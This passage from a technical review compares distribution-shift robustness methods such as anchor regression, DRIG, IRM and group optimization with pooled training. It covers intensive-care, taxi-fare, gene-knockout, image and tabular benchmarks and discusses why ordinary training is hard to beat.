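For a linear model, the adjustment minimizes the squared error on local patients plus a penalty on the distance from the imported coefficients. With few patients, the coefficients stay close to the imported ones, and more data can move them further. For boosted trees, the adjustment keeps all the splits and changes only the leaf values. Each new value is a weighted average of the imported value and the value that best fits the local patients, and leaves without local patients keep their imported values. This requires much less data than learning new trees.

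In five of the six core databases, the imported data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, depending on the task. They stopped being useful once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. Salzburg was an exception and resembled the Chicago hospitals. In the children's hospital, the imported data were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients for predicting creatinine or lactate. The upper thresholds are less certain than the lower ones. Amsterdam, for instance, has fewer than 9,000 patients with creatinine outcomes, so Londschien and colleagues extrapolated its curves to reach 10,000.

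Local outcomes also make it easier to choose γ, because an analyst no longer has to guess the size of the shift. When adjusting a model, Londschien and colleagues selected γ by ordinary cross-validation on the local patients, which is valid because the hospital will use the model on patients from the same population.

*Causality-oriented robustness* reports a similar pattern in single-cell data. The paper tests DRIG-A, the version of DRIG that adapts to the target, and DRIG-A+, a more flexible version with a matrix of tuning parameters. The test data combined 50 environments in which different interventions had altered the cells. With fairly few labelled test cells, both versions predicted better than every method that used only the training data, including DRIG. DRIG-A+ also predicted better than OLS fitted only to the labelled test cells, but this advantage shrank as the number of those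 cells grew.

### A smaller intensive-care test

The same paper applies DRIG to two of the databases that Londschien and colleagues used. The task was to use 31 variables to predict a patient's average heart rate on the third day in intensive care. The training data came from 784 patients in the multi-hospital US database, with four US regions as environments, and the test data came from 67 patients in Boston.

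DRIG had a lower squared error than OLS on the pooled data, but anchor regression and group optimization did not. DRIG also did better among the patients whose heart rates were hardest to predict. One explanation is that the four regions differ mainly in the spread of their measurements, which anchor regression ignores. The data contained no suitable reference environment, so DRIG's success here does not follow from its theorem.

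With only 67 test patients, however, chance can strongly affect the results. If the errors are Gaussian, the standard error of the estimated mean squared error is about 17 percent of its value. Comparisons between methods are more precise, since all methods are tested on the same patients and tend to make similar errors. But a gain of 1 percent, which anchor boosting achieved for creatinine in the older Boston database, would still be very hard to detect. The failure of anchor regression in this test therefore doesn't contradict the results of the larger study.

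### Taxi fares before and during the pandemic

Londschien tested CVaR anchor regression, which gives more weight to rare large shifts, on New York taxi trips. The training data were about 6 million trips from July 2019, and the test data were 202,790 trips from April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The models used distance, duration, time of day, payment type and a few other variables to predict the logarithm of the total amount paid. The anchor was the zone where the trip began, which gave 261 environments in the training data and 235 in the test data.

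Londschien computed the squared error in each zone and averaged it over all zones and over the worst tenth, weighting each zone by its number of trips. Ordinary anchor regression with a large γ can reduce the error in the worst zones. Using a smaller γ and concentrating the penalty on the zones with the largest mean residuals reduced it further, while the overall average stayed about the same. This held for a linear model, boosted trees and a small neural network. Errors were also lower across roughly the worst fifth of zones.

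A random batch for training the neural network may contain only one or two trips from a quiet zone, which is too few to estimate that zone's mean residual. Londschien therefore drew 32 trips from every zone for each batch and subtracted an estimate of the error due to chance. This is practical with 261 zones but would be difficult with many thousands of environments.

The pandemic was a real and unplanned shift, and the test set is large enough that random error matters little for most zones. However, Londschien matched the models by their average error in April 2020. Someone choosing γ and α (the fraction of the data on which the penalty concentrates) in July 2019 could not have done this, so the comparison shows that better combinations exist but not that an analyst would find them. The test also uses largely the same zones at a different time, which is probably easier than predicting fares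 in another city.

### Gene knockouts and shifts in new directions

In hospital and taxi data, nobody knows how much of the shift lies in directions that also varied in training. Kostin and colleagues controlled this by using real data from an experiment in which biologists had switched off individual genes in single cells. They could choose which of these disturbances appeared in training and which appeared only in the test.

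They selected 28 genes as outcomes and predicted each from the three genes whose activity correlated most strongly with it. For every outcome, they had data on undisturbed cells and on cells in which one of the three predictor genes had been knocked out. Each training set combined the undisturbed cells with cells from one type of knockout. In one test set, every cell had the same knockout as in training, and in the others, some or all cells had one of the other two knockouts. Three training sets per outcome and four test sets for each gave 336 comparisons.

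When all disturbances were familiar, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors. Once some were new, both did worse than OLS. They also did worse than the predictor that Kostin and colleagues designed for unknown directions, and this gap widened as the share of new disturbances grew. As the test cells differed more from the undisturbed ones, the errors of the established methods, including invariant causal prediction, rose considerably, while the new predictor's error stayed fairly stable.

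This is probably because the penalty shifted weight onto the two genes left undisturbed in training, as Kostin and colleagues' theory suggests.

The predictor of Kostin and colleagues worked well on the knockout data even though real cells need not follow its linear model. But knockouts suit its assumptions, because each one strongly disturbs a single predictor. A new hospital may differ moderately in many respects at once, including in the outcome and in unmeasured variables, and the model excludes differences of these last two kinds. The hospital's analysts also can't read off the share of new directions as one can in the knockout data. They do, however, have reason to rely less on a measurement that has moved far outside its training range.

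## Benchmarks of invariance-based methods against ordinary training

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers tested their own methods. A benchmark runs many methods on the same tasks and tries the same number of settings for each. The large benchmarks of invariance-based methods show how hard it is to improve on pooled training, but they leave out anchor regression and CoRe, so their results are only indirect evidence about the two penalties.

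### Image classification

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark with seven image datasets. Each dataset is divided into environments, which in PACS are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all environments but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every environment. For each method, they tried 20 random draws of settings such as the learning rate and the penalty strength. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

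Pooled training did better than the best published results on all four datasets for which they made this comparison. On one of them, Office-Home, it reached 67.5 percent, compared with 65.5. They attribute this mainly to a larger network, altered copies of the training images and careful tuning, and note that other methods might gain from the same techniques. When they gave nine methods the same conditions, none had an average accuracy more than one point above that of pooled training. The averages, in percent, depended more on how they chose the settings:

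| Data used to choose the settings | Pooled training | IRM | Group optimization | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.2 |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 64.7 |
| Images from the test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 69.4 |

IRM's small lead over pooled training in the last row comes entirely from one dataset, a set of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label reverses in one of three environments. There IRM reached 70.2 percent and pooled training 58.5. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0 percent and pooled training 70.7. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings on held-out images from the training environments, both methods scored about 52 percent on the coloured digits. Some IRM settings protected against the reversal, but they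 reduced accuracy on familiar data, so ordinary validation rejected them. Choosing γ by ordinary cross-validation has the same drawback.

Validating on whole environments left out of training, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend for choosing γ, gave the lowest averages. Most of the difference again comes from the coloured digits. That dataset has three environments, so hiding one for the test and leaving out another for validation leaves only one for training, and IRM is then no different from ordinary training. On the other six datasets, the accuracy of pooled training was only 0.8 points lower under this rule than under ordinary validation. The low averages are therefore a reason for caution about the rule when there are very few environments, but not in general.

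Later work on images found similar results. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that most existing methods perform about as well as pooled training on WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, although its own method did better on almost all the datasets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, concludes from DomainBed and WILDS that model selection, data coverage and equal tuning budgets can matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

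### Intensive-care records

In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) ran a similar comparison on 334,812 intensive-care stays from four databases. They trained neural networks on three databases to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis in the fourth. They compared pooled training with five other methods, including V-REx and group optimization. They chose settings from ten random draws, using held-out patients from the training databases. They measured AUROC, the probability (0.5 for guessing) that a model ranks a random patient who has the event above one who does not.

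No method was consistently better than pooled training. Group optimization was significantly better in 2 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. V-REx produced the largest gain but also some large losses. For kidney injury, it raised the AUROC from 0.683 to 0.754 in the Swiss database but lowered it from 0.804 to 0.656 in the multi-hospital US database. The published version, *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability* (2024), adds that good performance at a new hospital still depended on having compatible hospitals in the training data.

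Londschien and colleagues later applied anchor regression to nine databases, including these four, and contrast their gains with this benchmark. On the four shared databases, however, their gains were also small, at most about 1 percent of the squared error for creatinine.

The AUROC would also have missed one kind of error that the anchor penalty acts on, which is overstating every patient's risk by the same amount. The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so a uniform shift leaves it unchanged. Rockenschaub and colleagues found that pooled models frequently overestimated risk in new databases, so there was room for an improvement that the AUROC, their main measure, could not detect.

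### Causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, asked whether models that use only causes of the outcome hold up better in new environments. They used 16 tabular tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, most of them from a benchmark called TableShift. For each task, they used published research to identify the features that almost certainly influence the outcome. They also defined a broader set of "arguably causal" features. To predict diabetes, for example, they classed 4 of 25 features as causal, including education and former smoking, and 17 as at least arguably causal. They gave each learning method 50 tuning trials and selected models by accuracy on familiar data.

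In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were at least as accurate as models with either causal set, up to statistical error, both on familiar data and in new environments. The drop in accuracy from familiar data to new environments was significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks. Hospital mortality was the only task where the drop was smaller with causal features, and there the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

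The narrow causal sets were a weak basis for comparison, however. In seven tasks, models restricted to them did little more than predict the more common outcome, and for hospital mortality the set contained only 5 of 7,491 features. The arguably causal features allow a fairer comparison. In 15 of the 16 tasks, models using them had about the same drop in accuracy as models using all features, so leaving out the remaining features added no stability to offset any accuracy lost.

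Five tasks included features that are effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure as a consequence of diabetes. Adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks. In two of them, however, models that used only the effects did extremely badly in new environments.

Nastl and Hardt also tested IRM, V-REx and three related methods on the eight tasks with enough training environments. None outperformed ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned a cause in only one of the six tasks for which they report results. Nastl and Hardt did not test anchor regression or CoRe.

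Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, dispute what Nastl and Hardt's comparison means. They examined three tasks with especially large performance gaps between models using causal features and models using all features. Many features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in a task on income, had the relationships with the outcome that changed most between environments, while those of many other features hardly changed. Either the labels were wrong or unmeasured variables confounded the relationships, so Nastl and Hardt did not compare stable features with unstable ones. Nastl and Hardt agree that their results do not contradict the theory, but they question how often its assumptions hold in data of this kind. An analyst who picks causal features from expert knowledge would face the same problem.

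### Recent tabular results

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, compared five methods on TableShift data. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| | Familiar data, all features | New environments, all features | New environments, arguably causal features | New environments, causal features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 85.2 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 69.9 |
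| Ordinary neural network | 83.6 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 69.7 |
| Group optimization | 78.4 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 69.6 |
| IRM | 71.2 | 64.9 | 63.0 | 61.2 |
| V-REx | 59.7 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 56.6 |

These figures are averages over five random choices of settings, without tuning, so the low figures for IRM and V-REx partly reflect those methods' sensitivity to their settings. Slides for a later version, *When Shifts Happen* (2026), give 80.9 percent in new environments for the ordinary network, 79.6 for group optimization and 65.5 for IRM. Group optimization is about one point behind the ordinary network in both versions. The gap between using all features and using the arguably causal ones is small, and which set does better depends on the method. This suggests that the main loss comes from using too few features. Reddy and colleagues discuss anchor regression but did not test it or CoRe.

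### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

The shifts in most benchmarks may be too mild for robust methods to show an advantage, in which case these methods should do better once misleading relationships weaken enough or reverse. Machlanski and colleagues simulated an outcome as the sum of one causal feature's effect, s times a combination of non-causal features, and noise. After training at s = 1, the model with all features did better when tested at s = 1, and the model with only the causal feature did better at s = −1.

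Assume that the causal and non-causal features are independent and that the noise has variance 1. Let v be the variance that the non-causal features contribute in training, and let s be the fraction of their relationship's training strength that remains at test time. The model with all features has an expected squared error of 1 + (1 − s)²v, and the causal model has 1 + s²v. The two are equal at s = 0.5, so leaving out the non-causal features lowers the expected error only if their relationship with the outcome loses more than half its strength.

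Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, derive conditions of this kind for benchmarks in general and show that when the misleading relationships reverse, accuracy on familiar data no longer correlates strongly with accuracy on new data. The coloured digits fit this explanation, since they contain a reversal and IRM could do much better there. The intensive-care results fit it less well. For kidney injury in the Swiss database, pooled training had an AUROC of 0.683, against 0.826 for a locally trained model. Most of the robust methods did little to reduce this large loss, though such a loss need not come from a reversed relationship. *INCONVENIENT* (2026), a tabular benchmark with about 15,500 shifts of different types and difficulty, allows researchers to vary the severity of the shift directly.

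Another explanation is that the training environments are too few or too similar. A method that compares environments can learn nothing from a relationship that is the same in all of them, and Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that IRM can fail unless environments outnumber the unstable features. If this is the reason, robust methods should improve as environments are added. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that their three training databases may have been too few, but they also point out that ordinary training benefits from additional hospitals. Two earlier studies of the US database of about 200 hospitals struggled to find groups of hospitals to which ordinary models transferred badly. With so many hospitals, a new one probably resembles at least one in the training data. Robust methods may therefore help only when there are enough environments to reveal what varies but too few to cover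 that variation.

A more pessimistic explanation is that the training data do not determine the best robust predictor. Kostin and colleagues proved this for shifts in directions that never varied in training. No method or tuning rule that uses only training data can then succeed reliably, but access to the test environment should help. In DomainBed, this happened on the coloured digits, where IRM's accuracy rose by 18 points with test images for validation. Across all seven datasets, however, the same access raised the accuracy of pooled training by only about two points and left the methods almost level, so it did not reveal a much better predictor on the other datasets. The strongest evidence for this explanation is still Kostin and colleagues' gene-knockout experiment, in which anchor regression did better than OLS only under familiar disturbances.

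Reddy and colleagues attribute the poor performance of invariance-based methods to hidden confounding. If a hidden confounder varies between environments, the relationship between the measured features and the outcome changes too, and there may be no predictor based on those features that is both stable and accurate. Non-causal features can then help, because they carry information about the hidden variable. In a simulation, they found that ordinary regression, IRM, V-REx and group optimization all got the sign of the relationship wrong. Adding summaries of each environment's features, such as their mean and spread, recovered the right sign. Adding a feature that reflected the hidden variable improved the predictions further.

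This explanation correctly predicts Nastl and Hardt's finding that effects of the outcome improve a causal model. Direct evidence from real data is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much the outcome still depends on the environment once the features are known, and report values of about 2 for seven of their eight datasets. But this quantity cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome. It must also equal a simple combination of three other quantities they report, which gives values between 0.02 and 0.42. These are still above zero, but the relationship between the features and the outcome can change without a hidden confounder, for example when a state rewrites its eligibility rules for food stamps.

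If IRM performs poorly mainly because of hidden confounding, its results are weak evidence about anchor regression, because the anchor model, unlike IRM's condition, allows for hidden confounders.

The four explanations are compatible. Nastl and Hardt add a simpler one for tabular data. If environments differ only in how common each combination of features is, and the outcome depends on the features in the same way everywhere, then the best classifier in one environment is also the best in the others. Training for robustness then gains nothing, and it is sensible to predict the outcome from all the features as accurately as possible.

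### Accuracy in the worst environment

Defenders of robust methods can argue that average accuracy is the wrong measure, since a method meant to limit the worst-case risk may succeed at its purpose even with a lower average. Londschien notes that researchers often judge robustness by the worst environments or by a high quantile of the error. Some benchmarks report enough detail to check worst-case performance. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists accuracy on PACS for each environment, with most figures taken from DomainBed, and Rockenschaub and colleagues give results for each database. The table shows each method's result in its own worst test environment. CORAL makes a network's internal features vary in the same way in every environment.

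| | Pooled training | Group optimization | V-REx | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (accuracy, percent) | 79.3 | 78.3 | not listed | 78.8 |
| Death (AUROC) | 0.791 | 0.801 | 0.791 | 0.785 |
| Kidney injury (AUROC) | 0.683 | 0.686 | 0.656 | 0.713 |
| Sepsis (AUROC) | 0.711 | 0.714 | 0.672 | 0.712 |

On PACS, pooled training had the best worst-environment accuracy of the ten methods, and IRM had 76.1 percent. On the intensive-care data, group optimization was slightly ahead of pooled training on all three tasks, but by no more than about one or two standard errors. Only CORAL's gain on kidney injury is clearly larger than chance would explain. Judged by its worst-environment performance, group optimization therefore no longer trails pooled training on the medical data, but the robust methods are not clearly better overall.

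The reply has more support when the groups at risk are already in the training data. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports worst-group results on five tabular datasets. Three of the methods it tests give more weight to examples with large losses but differ in how they limit the weights. One of them, χ²-DRO, had an average worst-group score of 47.8, compared with 44.7 for an ordinary neural network and 46.0 for XGBoost. Its mean score was 70.0, compared with 72.1 and 72.9, so it traded average performance for protection as intended. But another of the three, KL-DRO, scored lower than both ordinary models on both measures. On three of the five datasets, one of the reweighting methods had a better worst-group score than the ordinary network and boosted trees, but it was a different method each time, so the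 benefit depends on choosing the right one for the data.

Gene experiments give the clearest support for invariance-based methods, because the interventions are strong and researchers know which genes they disturbed. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues found that using an invariant subset of genes led to less severe errors than pooled training when an intervention hit a non-causal predictor. Pooled training still worked well when the intervention hit a cause. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* compares methods including anchor regression and DRIG on single-cell data. DRIG had the lowest worst-case error in most settings when combined with a penalty that discourages the squared error from varying with the size of the prediction. The paper describes CoRe but does not test it.

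The hardest test environment in a benchmark may not be the hardest that could occur. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) searches for the hardest environment compatible with the training data and an assumed causal diagram. On the coloured digits, the worst-case risk of group optimization was much larger than standard benchmarks suggest. A benchmark with four hospitals or four styles of picture can show that a method fails, but it cannot guarantee how the method will perform in the worst case.
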